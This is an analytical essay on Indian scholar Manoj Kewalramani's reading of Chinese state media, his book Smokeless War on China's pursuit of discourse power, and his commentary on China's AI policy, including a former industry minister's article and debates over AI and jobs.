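# Manoj Kewalramani on China's AI governance and what it means for India

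## Who Kewalramani is and how he reads the People's Daily

Manoj Kewalramani is an Indian scholar of Chinese politics at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. He writes Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that translates and comments on the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, and he wrote *Smokeless War* (2021), a book on China's conduct during the Covid-19 pandemic. Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects he covers, and he studies it as he studies economic policy or Taiwan, by reading what the party-state (the Party and the government it directs, as one system) publishes in Chinese. The weight of his remarks on AI therefore depends a good deal on how much an outsider can learn from such texts.

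### From newsrooms to a think tank

Kewalramani worked as a journalist in India and China for more than a decade before turning to research. In *How to read the People's Daily*, a summer 2023 interview with Jonathan Landreth, he said he lived in China from 2011 to 2016 and, from 2013, worked on international news as a digital media editor at CGTN, the English-language arm of the state broadcaster. During the 2014 Umbrella protests in Hong Kong, his seniors ran nothing for a long time, then ran reports on how the protests inconvenienced people. Kewalramani argued that the reports should also explain why people were protesting. He was told that the Western press was covering the protesters, so CGTN would provide balance by covering the other side. He thought even the person who told him this did not believe it.

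At CGTN he saw how state media adopt a political line, which was more useful for his later work. Editors there treated Xinhua, the state news agency, as their benchmark. They waited until the line was clear and then followed it.

Kewalramani chairs the Indo-Pacific Studies Programme at Takshashila, according to Rupa Publications' author biography, *Manoj Kewalramani*. He was still publishing there in July 2026, when the Takshashila Institution's *Our Research* listed a new article of his on India's investment rules. He was a visiting senior fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore from November 2023 to February 2024 and, as of June 2024, a non-resident senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's profile, *Manoj Kewalramani*. He gave expert testimony to the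 commission, which advises the US Congress, in 2022 and 2024.

### The newspaper

The front page of the People's Daily has little news. Kewalramani compares it to a corporate bulletin on what the chief executive, in this case Xi Jinping, has been doing. In the layout he described to Landreth, page two usually has domestic economic stories, page three foreign affairs and page four more domestic stories. After that comes the theory page, where officials and scholars set out policy arguments at length. He finds it dry, though it sometimes has an interesting interpretation of a policy or a slogan. Near the back is a page of world news, which he calls the only place in the paper for bad news. It might report inflation in Britain or a train accident, and it usually has something bad from the United States.

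The People's Daily is useful as evidence mostly because of its rank. It is the Central Committee's own outlet, and other Chinese media take their tone from it on important policies. When its editors start or stop giving a subject space, they are judging what the leadership wants officials to pay attention to. Kewalramani notes, for example, that the paper rarely mentions India, and he reads this as a sign of where India ranks in Beijing's view of the world.

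### The newsletter

The project began as pandemic research. Kewalramani told Andrew Peaple (2022), in *Manoj Kewalramani on Reading the People’s Daily, Daily*, that in March or April 2020, around the time Wuhan was reopening, he wanted to know what the Party was saying to itself about the virus. He posted summaries on a small blog while he worked on his book. Blogging became a habit, and the blog became the newsletter, which takes him about two and a half hours on an average morning.

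Tracking People's Daily's issue for 11 March 2026, *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026), is a typical example. Kewalramani starts with the front page, which covers the funeral of the Party elder Song Ping, and notes that Song's obituary fills page 4. From page 3 he translates accounts of two phone calls by the foreign minister, Wang Yi, about the war in Iran. From page 6 he takes a military spokesman's remarks on Taiwan and on a 6.9 per cent rise in the defence budget. He then turns to a long article on AI by a former industry minister, from the theory page.

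Most of the translated passages have the Chinese text directly after the English, so a reader of Chinese can check the translation. In *How to Grok the CCP*, a late 2021 interview with Jordan Schneider, Kewalramani said that his language skills "leave much more to be desired", and he recommended machine translation for getting the gist of a document.

It is easy to quote the newsletter and credit Kewalramani with a view he was only passing on, for instance that China has made major breakthroughs in chips. English followed by Chinese is the newspaper's text. Sentences with "I found" or "I think" are Kewalramani's, as when he writes that the former minister is more relaxed about AI and jobs than he would be. He also often summarises an argument in his own words ("He then essentially makes the case that..."). In these summaries he chooses what to emphasise, but the opinion is still the Chinese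 author's. The highlighting inside the translated article is also Kewalramani's.

He also writes about what the paper's editors leave out, and tries to work out whether they were short of space or the Party preferred not to mention the subject. Some issues of his newsletter contain no translation of the day's paper. In July 2026, for example, he sent subscribers *What's Changed in India's Approach to Chinese Investment & What's Not*, an analysis he had put together in an immigration queue. Apart from some quoted press reports, it is all his own commentary.

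He also uses the newsletter, Tracking People's Daily, to distribute The Great Power Show, his podcast on international relations. The podcast covers technology as one part of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. In his introduction to *The Trump-Xi Summit*, an episode from about spring 2026 with Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, he described a year of "tariff battles, technology frictions, and an uneasy truce". The topics he listed were who drives US policy on China and what Xi has learned from dealing with Trump, and did not include AI. He also gives interviews about his method, including *Reading the People's Daily* (2021), an episode of the CSIS podcast Pekingology. News organisations quote him on China, and the Takshashila Institution lists entries for CNN in February 2025, filed under high-tech geopolitics, and the Washington Post that June.

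### The case for the method

Kewalramani told Landreth that the People's Daily is written for cadres, the Party's officials, and is "not meant for people like you and me". The Party has close to 100 million members, and a leadership that wants them to act in a certain way has to keep telling them what it expects. He likens this to a company repeating its goals and code of conduct to staff, which would also explain why the paper is so repetitive. Xinhua and other outlets then repeat the paper's tone, in what he calls command communication, until it reaches people who only look at social media. He never had a serious conversation with anyone in China who found the People's Daily relevant to their daily life, but he doesn't count that against its influence, because the message reaches them anyway.

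This part of Kewalramani's argument seems solid, and he had watched the relay from inside at CGTN. It does need the qualification he gives, which is that foreign audiences now also hear what leaders say at home. He told Schneider that such communication is often "also external signaling". A paragraph on sharing AI with developing countries, for example, could be guidance for Chinese officials or a pitch to foreign governments, and quite possibly both.

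His claim that the wording carries instructions is harder to establish. He tracks when a slogan enters the paper, how often and in what context it recurs, and when it fades. With Peaple, he worked through the example of "common prosperity", which became prominent in August and September 2021. At first, writers in the paper struggled to define it. Over the following months, more and more articles explained that it did not mean hard redistribution or a welfare state, and some warned against cultivating lazy people. By May 2022, the premier's annual report had mentioned it only once, and the secretary of the trade union federation used it twice in an article without elaborating. Kewalramani concluded that the leadership had lowered its priority and that there had been a serious debate in the autumn.

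But he could see the debate only "in hindsight", and the wording is often too vague to be an ordinary instruction. When Xi calls for high-quality development that improves people's livelihoods, he sets a goal but no parameters. Kewalramani suggests that vagueness leaves local officials room to experiment, protects the top leaders from blame and suits a secretive system, and that Xi probably does not know the parameters himself. These explanations are plausible. A cadre reading the paper gets a direction and has to guess at much of the rest, and outsiders have to guess too. When Beijing cracked down on online education in 2021, investment bank analysts went back to Xi's old speeches and decided that he had announced it in 2014, to which Kewalramani responded that Xi "says a lot of things".

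Kewalramani is wary of overreading. After Xi's speech for the Party's centenary in 2021, foreign media read a phrase about broken heads and bleeding skulls as a sign of coming conflict. Kewalramani thought it was a colloquialism chosen to stir a domestic audience. He has also caught himself overreading. He first took a long commentary praising Zhou Enlai's diplomacy in the 1950s as somebody telling Xi to be more personable abroad. He later settled on a more ordinary reading, that China should pay more attention to the developing world, because it fit subsequent policy.

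Zero-COVID, China's policy of stamping out every outbreak, is the best test of how he reads the People's Daily, because he went on record about it twice. In May 2022 he told Peaple that regular readers of the paper had known from very early on that the policy would not shift, despite Western reports of a debate about living with the virus. The policy did hold for months more. When the US commission asked him that August whether protests might end it, he thought this unlikely and expected a gradual phase-out. The government dropped the policy abruptly in December, after protests, which he told Landreth left him "with egg on my face". He had read the leadership's commitment correctly, but nothing in the paper prepared him for how the policy collapsed.

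Kewalramani says outsiders explain China by projecting their own worldview onto it, and miss how much its leaders worry about domestic matters such as employment, prices and social stability. He told Schneider in 2021 that research abroad based on Party documents was "really poor", and that very few people in India looked at what the Party says to itself. The complaint is fair, but reading only official text can also lead to oversimplification. He acknowledges this unprompted, saying that people who do so "miss the diversity of thought that exists in China" and start to believe that everyone there thinks alike. He thinks there is more debate in China than foreigners assume, much of it in academic writing that they could get but don't. This suggests reading the People's Daily along with many other sources.

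### Intentions, results and disagreements

Official text is much better evidence of what leaders intend than of what happens. Kewalramani told Landreth that someone who read only the People's Daily would not know about terrible floods in China until the paper reported that the government had compensated the victims. The reader could then work backwards. Similarly, food shortages during the 2022 Shanghai lockdown appeared as announcements of measures to prevent them. The editors report economic figures for whichever period sounds best.

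He responds by triangulating, comparing the paper with data and with the work of foreign reporters in China. He thinks the common description of Chinese politics as a black box fits only top personnel decisions, and prefers to call it a stained glass window, which lets some light through.

He also ranks the documents. In the course he sketched for Schneider, students would begin with leaders' speeches and the official summaries of Politburo meetings. They would then read the long "opinions" that the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issue together, each with its guiding ideology, principles, targets and rather abstract pathways. Finally, they would study how each ministry interpreted the text, since interpretations sometimes differ widely, and what happened on the ground. The exercise is meant to examine the gap between intention and result. A daily newsletter about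 one newspaper can mostly do only the first part of this.

A theory-page article ranks fairly low on this scale. It is an argument by someone with standing, but it doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Kewalramani was suitably careful in describing the AI article of March 2026 as "a significant perspective among China’s elite" rather than as policy.

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, starts instead with a finished AI regulation, breaks it into its terms and requirements, and traces each one back to whoever introduced it. The results are often not what a reader of leaders' speeches would expect. The 2022 rules on synthetic media use the term "deep synthesis" because the technology company Tencent promoted it in place of the politically toxic "deepfakes". The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms protect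 delivery workers because academics and journalists had documented how algorithms were pressuring them. Sheehan describes a funnel with four layers: events in the real world, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" where scholars and companies argue, and the bureaucracies that write the text. As of 2023, most of the work on AI rules had happened in the last two layers. Xi set a direction (AI should be safe, reliable and controllable) and, as far as Sheehan could tell, left the details to others.

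If that is right, it limits what readers can learn about AI from the People's Daily, because the paper is most useful for following the top leadership's priorities, and much of the content of AI rules has come from lower down. The two approaches overlap, though. Sheehan traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" through state media to a 2017 Party backlash against ByteDance's apps, which is the kind of slogan-tracking Kewalramani does every morning. But Sheehan's method needs a finished rule to start from, while Kewalramani can pick up a theme before any rule exists.

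Neither man's method predicts timing well. Kewalramani says the timing of a policy is "really, really difficult to figure out". Sheehan thought a draft of a national AI law could come out in late 2023 or 2024, but the government published none in either year.

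## Smokeless War and the idea of discourse power

Kewalramani was working on *Smokeless War: China's Quest for Geopolitical Dominance* when he began reading the People's Daily every morning. Bloomsbury India published the book in 2021. It covers the party-state's response to COVID-19 in 2020, in domestic politics, diplomacy and messaging, and ends with Joe Biden's election. Some web pages give the subtitle as "China's Quest for Global Primacy", and one of them, the Takshashila Institution's page, is dated April 2019, months before the outbreak. Although the book is not about AI, its main idea, discourse power, is useful for understanding what China's leaders want from AI diplomacy.

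Chinese officials called their fight against the virus a smokeless war. In *Smokeless War*, a review of Kewalramani's book of the same name, Venkataraman Ganesan (2021) traces the phrase to a speech by the foreign minister. Kewalramani uses it for a second fight, over whose version of the pandemic the world would believe.

### What discourse power means

The Chinese word for discourse power is *huayuquan*, which Ganesan explains as the right to speak and be heard, or to speak with authority. In practice it means the ability to get others to accept one's account of events and terms of debate.

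The book has a good example of the second part, which is harder to spot. A Chinese human rights society co-hosted an event on racism in the United States at the UN Human Rights Council. At another of its webinars, a Chinese professor said that equality in America was only an ideal, since many disadvantaged people there die from socioeconomic inequality. A listener who agreed with him could still believe every report of abuses in Xinjiang, but would now be judging human rights partly by living standards, which suits Beijing much better than a debate about detention.

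Propaganda is one means of getting discourse power. Nadège Rolland (2020) writes in *China's Pandemic Power Play* that Chinese elites want to win recognition and respect for their ideas, and so change how others think and behave without forcing them. The Party pursues this through "propaganda work", partly by repeating its message until no one can hear any other. A government can therefore produce a huge amount of propaganda and have very little discourse power. Manoj Joshi, in *Manoj Kewalramani's 'Smokeless War' offers insights into CPC working*, stresses that the Party also backs its words with policies, which it carries out ruthlessly. Locking down cities and testing people en masse, for example, allowed it to say in 2020 that China had contained the virus.

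The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" for the ability to shape what others want through attraction. CCP Watch (2018) suggests "soft power with Chinese characteristics" as a first approximation of discourse power. The two overlap, but people can accept a government's terms of debate without finding the country attractive. The Party also pursues discourse power by silencing people, which has little to do with attraction. The elite definition of discourse power excludes coercion, but Beijing has used trade to defend its account of the outbreak. When Australia called for an independent investigation, Rolland notes, China suspended beef imports from four large Australian processors and proposed an 80 per cent tariff on barley.

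### From crisis to opportunity

Kewalramani starts with a threat to the Party's rule. The police had investigated Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about a new virus. When he died of COVID-19, people posted their grief and anger online, and censors quickly removed the posts. On 23 February 2020, Xi told officials that the epidemic was "a crisis and a big test".

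The Party first had to regain control of the story at home. Ganesan retells the book's account of three critics. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua University, blamed Xi's concentration of power for paralysing the system. Police detained him for six days on an allegation of soliciting prostitutes, which his friends rejected, and the university sacked him. The property tycoon Ren Zhiqiang called Xi a clown who had stripped naked and insisted on being emperor. He got 18 years in prison, officially for corruption. Speaking from outside China, Cai Xia, a retired professor at the Central Party School, called the Party a "political zombie", and the Party expelled her.

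The Party also changed its story about Li. The police had treated him as a troublemaker, but in early April the Hubei provincial government declared him a martyr. Kewalramani told Peaple that once the People's Daily has reported the government's response to a disaster, it generally prints emotional stories that draw the victims into the official account, such as one about a doctor who works for 20 hours at a stretch. Joshi concludes from the book that Xi most needs to dominate the discourse with the Chinese people.

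With the virus apparently under control, the leadership could use this success abroad. China sent medical supplies and teams to other countries while its diplomats contested accounts of the virus's origins. Kewalramani also cites a New York Times investigation of the World Health Organization's (WHO) mission to China in February 2020. According to its sources, the WHO had agreed not to examine China's early response or begin investigating the animal source. The team spent about a day in Wuhan and did not visit the market. Chinese officials then argued over the wording of the team's report. Because Beijing controlled access to the country, it could bargain over which questions the experts asked without having to persuade anyone.

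Finally, the leadership presented the pandemic as evidence that its system worked better than others. In *China eyes strategic opportunity in its exercise of power*, a June 2021 interview in The Morung Express, Kewalramani said that the Party saw the United States as a declining power and liberal democracies as stagnant. It therefore believed that China still had a "window of strategic opportunity", and he expected it to take more risks. He later told Landreth that the pandemic had become a "legacy issue" for Xi, which he thought was why people in China found it so hard to criticise zero-COVID even after the government abandoned it.

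The domestic half of this argument is convincing, but it is less clear how much the pandemic changed China's behaviour abroad. Joshi is unsure whether COVID-19 made Beijing more assertive towards Taiwan, Hong Kong, India or its neighbours in the South China Sea. Rolland thinks the Party kept its old goals and tactics and that the crisis only accelerated its influence operations. On her reading, the Party would have looked for an opportunity in almost any crisis.

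### Masks for Italy

Ganesan quotes at length the book's account of Chinese aid to Italy, which illustrates the whole process. European governments were slow to help, and China sent medical teams. State media showcased their arrival, which was also streamed live on social media. Italian members of parliament received copies of *Cinitalia*, a bilingual Chinese state media magazine, with articles on the good relations between the two countries. The Chinese embassy posted drawings of Chinese and Italian medics carrying the burden of their nations together. Two foreign ministry spokespeople, Hua Chunying and Zhao Lijian, then shared doctored videos that purported to show Italians chanting "Grazie, Cina!" and clapping as the Chinese national anthem played.

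The aid was real, but the videos also portrayed a foreign public as already grateful for it. They probably had an audience in China as well as in Italy. Rolland finds that the Party cites praise from abroad to raise its standing at home. Twitter, where Zhao and Hua were active, is banned in China, but state media can report to people in China how warmly foreigners have thanked the country.

Then complaints about faulty test kits and poor masks came from at least ten countries, including the Netherlands, Spain, Turkey, India and Nepal. People were also angry at the idea that China was profiting from the emergency. In early April, Hua attacked "irresponsible" reporting on "so-called quality problems" and hinted at ulterior motives. Kewalramani calls some of these official statements awkward and even damaging. But he also records that while Hua was playing down the problem, Beijing was working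 to fix it by tightening certification and supervising manufacturers more closely.

Beijing did much better with the WHO than with the masks. Hospitals could test the masks themselves, and no spokesperson could persuade them to ignore the results. But outsiders needed China's permission to investigate the Wuhan market.

### Technology and the big companies

Kewalramani told Landreth that the pandemic had strengthened the state "in every sense", and mentioned privacy and industrial policy. He did not think this was unique to China. India's Supreme Court has recognised privacy as a fundamental right, yet most Indians went along with a government app that collected their health data and traced their contacts.

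The book came out as Beijing was cracking down on China's large technology firms, and reviewers looked to it for an explanation. Subhomoy Bhattacharjee found one in its chapters on the economy, in *China's changing Party line*, his August 2021 review for the Business Standard. Kewalramani wrote that the government had supported businesses more than people during the recovery, and that many who had lost income had neither jobs nor adequate social security. He quoted Premier Li Keqiang's remark that over 600 million people had a monthly income of barely 1,000 yuan. He argued that a lasting solution would need structural reform and, implicitly, a shift in political power. Bhattacharjee infers that the leadership did not want such a shift and put the burden on entrepreneurs instead, which he thinks explains the action against Alibaba, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi.

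This is possible, but it is the reviewer's theory. Kewalramani wrote the book in 2020, before most of the crackdown, and the passages Bhattacharjee quotes are about incomes and welfare. Ganesan instead treats Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, as a punished dissenter, because the authorities stopped the share offering of Ma's Ant Group after Ma criticised China's financial system in a speech. This is also the reviewer's own theory, and the passage doesn't quote the book.

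Kewalramani gave Landreth a less dramatic explanation in 2023. He said the Chinese government had acted early to set boundaries for technology, and had harmed some consumer companies in the process. It wanted to watch over domestic stability, company growth and investment flows, and to help set international technical standards. This seems more persuasive than either reviewer's theory, since it also explains rules that have nothing to do with inequality or Ma.

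Standard-setting is the closest of these motives to discourse power. Within China, official language can affect companies much more directly. Kewalramani told Peaple that if an opinion piece in the People's Daily called gaming the opium of the masses, government departments might act on it straight away. Gaming companies would have to take such an article seriously even if it didn't persuade them.

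### Praise and complaints

Both reviewers consider the book well researched. Joshi, who thinks only a handful of people in India study China in a meaningful way, praises its extensive use of Chinese media and experts. Ganesan says the notes and references are half as thick as the main text. His review is harsher on the Party than the book appears to be. He calls the Party's use of discourse "sinister", while the passages he quotes are mostly careful description.

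Joshi finds the title somewhat misleading because the book is largely about how the Party works inside China. This seems right, judging by Kewalramani's own description of the book. When Landreth asked him about the "global domination plan" in it, he explained the origin of the phrase "smokeless war" and went through the chapters' topics, but did not describe any such plan. Joshi also complains, fairly, that such a heavily referenced book has no index.

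Bhattacharjee felt that the events already seemed distant only months after they happened. The book has dated further since then, because it ends while China's handling of the virus still looked like a success, two years before zero-COVID collapsed. It is now most useful as a record of how the Party told the story in 2020.

### Seeking discourse power and having it

The book has far more evidence that China sought discourse power than that it obtained it. Kewalramani seems aware of the difference. He told The Morung Express that a state gains authority when the values it promotes spread among other states, but that values spread only when economic and military power backs them. He thinks India's leaders in the 1950s, who relied on peace and diplomacy without such power, did not really succeed. In his view, China built up its economy and military and "is now seeking legitimacy and authority",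 though he didn't say it had gained them.

In the same interview, he listed signs that China's conduct was working against it. The Quad, which groups the United States, India, Japan and Australia, had become more active, and governments were forming "circles of trust" for core technologies. Rolland was similarly puzzled in 2020 that Chinese diplomats had turned so combative when they wanted admiration. She tentatively suggested that they hoped to earn respect by acting strong, and that this might work better outside the Western democracies. Kewalramani made a similar point about audiences, telling Landreth that surveys of 15 to 17 countries give a false picture of how unpopular China is, because it has "significant sway in the developing world".

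He may well be right, but influence can come from loans and trade as much as from words. A government that depends on Chinese investment and repeats a Chinese slogan at the United Nations may believe the slogan, or may just want to stay on good terms with a creditor. In Kewalramani's own theory, norms need hard power behind them, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. To show that discourse had an effect of its own, one would need cases where governments adopted Beijing's language with little to gain, or kept using it after the money stopped.

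The gap does not seem to have closed either. CCP Watch wrote in 2018 that Beijing thought its influence over global values and governance should match its economic and military strength. Jash and Anupama (2025), in *Xi's Call to 'Tell the China Story Well'*, still start from the belief that China's voice lags behind its hard power. This is weak evidence of failure, because Beijing itself complains about the gap and uses it to justify asking for more influence.

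For AI, the idea of discourse power is most useful where governments are still arguing about the terms. It helps explain why Beijing would want to announce its own principles, as it did with the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and to host an organisation like the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Whoever defines "safe" or "fair" AI early has an advantage in later negotiations, much as Beijing did when it bargained over what the WHO team would study.

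It is much less useful for understanding the technology. It can't show how many advanced chips Chinese companies have or what a regulator will demand of them next year. A Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is more like a mask than the Wuhan market, because foreign engineers can test it themselves. If it works well and costs little, they may use it without accepting any of Beijing's views on how the world should govern AI.

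## How he reads China's domestic AI policy

Chinese leaders have to persuade other governments to accept their terms for AI, but at home they can issue orders. Officials usually justify those orders with the phrase "development and security", which means pursuing growth and controlling risk together. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it can cover dependence on foreign chips, hostile content and a faulty driverless car. The phrase does not rank the two goals, so officials have to judge which matters more at a given moment by how much leaders say about each. Kewalramani works with this sort of evidence.

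### The Politburo session of April 2025

Xi applied the formula to AI on 25 April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders. The Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) explains that members use these sessions to hear from experts and align the Party's position on an issue. The Politburo had held only one previous session on AI, in October 2018.

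According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted breakthroughs in basic theory and told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software. He wanted AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications", with companies leading and universities and research institutes working alongside them. The state would help through taxes, procurement and education. He called the risks of AI unprecedented and asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable.

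Xi also applied "controllable" to chips and software, but with a different meaning. DigiChina's *Forum* explains that in this context it means independence from problematic foreign suppliers. A model that runs entirely on Huawei chips would be controllable in this sense even if nobody could predict its behaviour.

The specialists in the forum disagreed about how much was new. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented, and that documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two, while this one gave it a paragraph. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since 2018. Xi mentioned neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the invited lecturer was a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition. Both observations are accurate, but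 the paragraph on risk follows three on technology, industry and policy support, so development still had most of Xi's attention.

Kewalramani does not appear to have published a comment on this session, or on the generative AI and labelling rules discussed below. He did cover AI Plus, the policy through which the State Council (2025) turned Xi's interest in applications into targets that August. His 27 August edition of Tracking People's Daily (2025) lists the policy's six areas: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It also reports the targets for new-generation smart devices and AI agents, which should reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030.

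He did not comment on the targets, although in the same edition he explained how a long feature on the war against Japan legitimised present-day policies. The targets would have benefited from explanation too, because in his translation they do not specify whose use counts or how much of it, which would let officials declare success on almost any basis. On a narrower measure, the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported in August 2026 that just over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI.

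### Miao Wei's article

Kewalramani's most substantial comment on domestic AI policy is in the 11 March 2026 edition of Tracking People's Daily, which covers a theory-page article by Miao Wei. Miao, a former industry minister, now helps run the economic committee of China's top political advisory body.

Much of the article comments on the April session. Miao quotes Xi's lines about a leap in China's AI strength, facing up to gaps and unprecedented risks, and he repeats other phrases without quotation marks. He adds many figures, several admissions of weakness and some specific proposals.

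He begins with China's strengths. The country is good at going "from 1 to N", by which he means applying what already exists on a huge scale. Chinese open-weight models (he calls them open-source) let small companies and individuals build AI tools cheaply. Huawei and Cambricon chips have relieved some of the pressure from foreign restrictions, and engineers make up for weaker chips by linking ten thousand or more in a cluster. China also has 1.125 billion internet users and more than five million STEM graduates a year. Its renewable power stations generated about 4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, more than the European Union's entire electricity consumption.

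Miao is more candid in the second part, on AI in the service of industry. China had built over 43,000 intelligent factories by the end of 2025, but he concedes that most rely on automated equipment and industrial software, with AI playing a fairly shallow role. He counts 1,509 Chinese large models, about 40 per cent of the world's total, though this count doesn't measure their quality. He also admits that Nvidia and other American companies still firmly control advanced chips and development tools.

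Miao recommends that manufacturers open their factories to universities and suppliers and share the risks and profits of new technology with them. He also recommends refitting existing machines. China has installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots since 2021, and Miao sees a large market in converting robots from fixed programs to intelligent control. He suggests leasing as a way to help smaller firms pay for this.

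Funding is the weakness Miao documents best. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced capital spending of about $650 billion for 2026, an average of over $160 billion each. Leading Chinese AI companies each spent roughly 100 billion yuan in 2025, or about $14 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. Miao is comparing one year's plans with the previous year's spending, and building costs differ, but these differences don't come close to explaining an elevenfold gap. China's entire national AI investment fund, at 60.06 billion yuan, is smaller than one leading Chinese company's annual spending. Miao therefore wants more specialised funds for early-stage companies, stock exchange listing rules that suit AI firms, loans secured on intellectual property and insurance against failed research.

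In the third part, on governance, Miao argues that the outputs of AI products are hard to explain and that regulatory sandboxes suit such products. A company would test a product on a limited scale and in limited settings, exempt from some existing rules. An economic development zone in Beijing did something like this in 2024, at a training base that offers companies computing power, data and help with compliance in one place. Miao wants clear conditions for entering and leaving a sandbox, and graded responses when something goes wrong.

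Near the end, he writes that older protections are falling short as models become more general, and that the dangers now go beyond data leaks and discrimination to deepfakes, "value infiltration" and "cognitive manipulation". He would put the main responsibility on companies, especially the leading ones, and have several government departments run a joint emergency system. Industries such as autonomous driving, healthcare and finance would hold regular drills for model poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model, and for adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to cause errors. These proposals add substance to Xi's request for an emergency response, which didn't describe one.

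### An elite view of AI

Kewalramani called the article "an extremely important read". He reads it as arguing mainly that government policy must make AI investment, research and applications strengthen China's industrial sector. That is accurate, since Miao wants manufacturing to be the "main battlefield" for combining AI research with industry.

It is less certain that the party-state shares Miao's emphasis. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in the DigiChina forum that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through adoption, without racing to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) rejects the idea that China's policy is "application-first", noting that central directives since 2018 have also stressed original innovation, that local governments began piloting AGI projects in 2020, and that deployment and frontier research reinforce each other. The April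 session fits Jamestown's view better, since Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory as well as applications. Miao himself describes generative AI as only a step towards AGI.

None of this contradicts Kewalramani, who presented the article as one significant perspective. Miao, a former industry minister, could be expected to emphasise factories. But Kewalramani's summary is rosier than the article in one respect, because it lists China's "strength in computing hardware" and omits Nvidia's hold on the industry and the spending gap. These are Miao's two most useful admissions, and a subscriber who skipped the long translation would miss them.

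Kewalramani also calls Miao's ideas on financing and sandboxes "worth reading", but doesn't say whether he thinks they would work. Miao doesn't specify which rules officials would waive in a sandbox, which matters because exempting a medical product from a licensing requirement is very different from exempting a chatbot from political censorship.

### The disagreement about jobs

Kewalramani disagrees with Miao about employment, calling him "far more sanguine" than he would be. He doubts Miao's comparison with earlier technologies because AI threatens more than "dirty, tiring, arduous, and dangerous" jobs. He credits Miao with wanting better social security and training. His objection is one sentence long, while Miao's argument has several steps of varying strength.

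Miao starts from the claim that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale, which was defensible in March 2026. Hiring demand in the first quarter fell 29 per cent from a year earlier for editors, 23 per cent for customer service staff and 21 per cent for visual designers, according to recruitment data in Global Neighbours' *How AI is rewiring white collar work in China*. Demand for people with large language model skills rose 73 per cent. The falls are steep, but they are in a few occupations and measure vacancies rather than lost jobs. Falling company revenue and the slow economy were still the main pressures. But the claim offers little reassurance about the next few years, because the Central Party School's own newspaper acknowledged in November 2025 that automation was eliminating jobs at an accelerating pace, as ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* reports.

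He then argues from history that AI will replace repetitive and procedural work, just as car drivers replaced carriage drivers and container loaders replaced dock porters. Kewalramani's objection is strongest here, because AI is also affecting work that is neither dirty nor dangerous. China Daily (2025) describes a language expert who had helped train an AI translation system every day and lost the job as soon as the system went live. In PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, an analyst at the firm Plenum says almost anyone with AI tools can now do software and multimedia tasks that used to require specialised training.

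Miao could reply that much translation and editing is repetitive. He wrote that machines replace dirty jobs first and then repetitive tasks, and Kewalramani's objection doesn't address that second stage. But if "repetitive" covers most office work, the historical comparison gets weaker, because displaced porters and factory hands, or at least their children, could move into offices, and it is much less obvious where office workers would go.

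Miao answers that AI will create new occupations. The labour ministry recognised 72 new professions between 2021 and 2025, more than 20 of them related to AI. Xinhua's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026) cites experts who estimate that each can provide work for 300,000 to 500,000 people in the short term. The AI-related professions would then provide at least six to ten million jobs, before subtracting any that AI destroys. Geopolitechs reports that experts close to the ministry think the new jobs could equal or outnumber the lost ones, although the kinds of work would change. But Bloomberg Economics analysts, quoted in Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights*, found that high-tech sectors were not creating enough jobs to offset losses in manufacturing, construction and finance. Those losses have many causes besides AI.

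The forecasts also rest on poor data. *China's Labor Market in AI Era*, a Yicai Global article, reports that O*NET, an American database of occupations, misses about 38 per cent of the main requirements in Chinese job advertisements. It also criticises popular research for treating AI's effect on some tasks as the end of whole occupations, which supports Miao's argument.

The last step in the argument is that workers can retrain for the new roles. Global Neighbours describes Xia Xue, who worked for a maker of short video dramas and had already moved into AI video editing. The company laid her off anyway, because easier tools let it hire cheaper, less experienced people. Training would not have saved her job, so Miao's proposals on labour rights and social security seem more important than his proposals on skills. Current law gives workers in her position little protection. ChinaTalk notes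 that an employer who wrongly dismisses someone because of automation may end up paying only the severance it already owed. Miao also expects people to have more leisure as productivity rises, but free time is little benefit to someone who has it because they were laid off.

Kewalramani is right about which jobs are exposed. The overall effect on employment is still uncertain, and he makes no forecast. By 2026 his worry was also common in Beijing. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking small groups of influential people in China's AI policy community to rank seven risks. The groups were more like focus groups than surveys. They ranked employment sixth in early 2024 and second two years later. In January 2026 the labour ministry announced that it would issue official documents on AI's impact on employment.

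### Rules on content

China's binding AI rules have dealt more with information than with jobs. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that required generated content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values" and banned content that contributed to subverting state power. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that the vague language gave regulators substantial leverage over technology companies, and that the draft did not cover the government's own use of AI. In a Carnegie Endowment study from the same year, Sheehan found that information control was a central goal of this draft and of the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The government issued the final version in July 2023 as "interim measures", and Miao still lists them among China's main AI rules.

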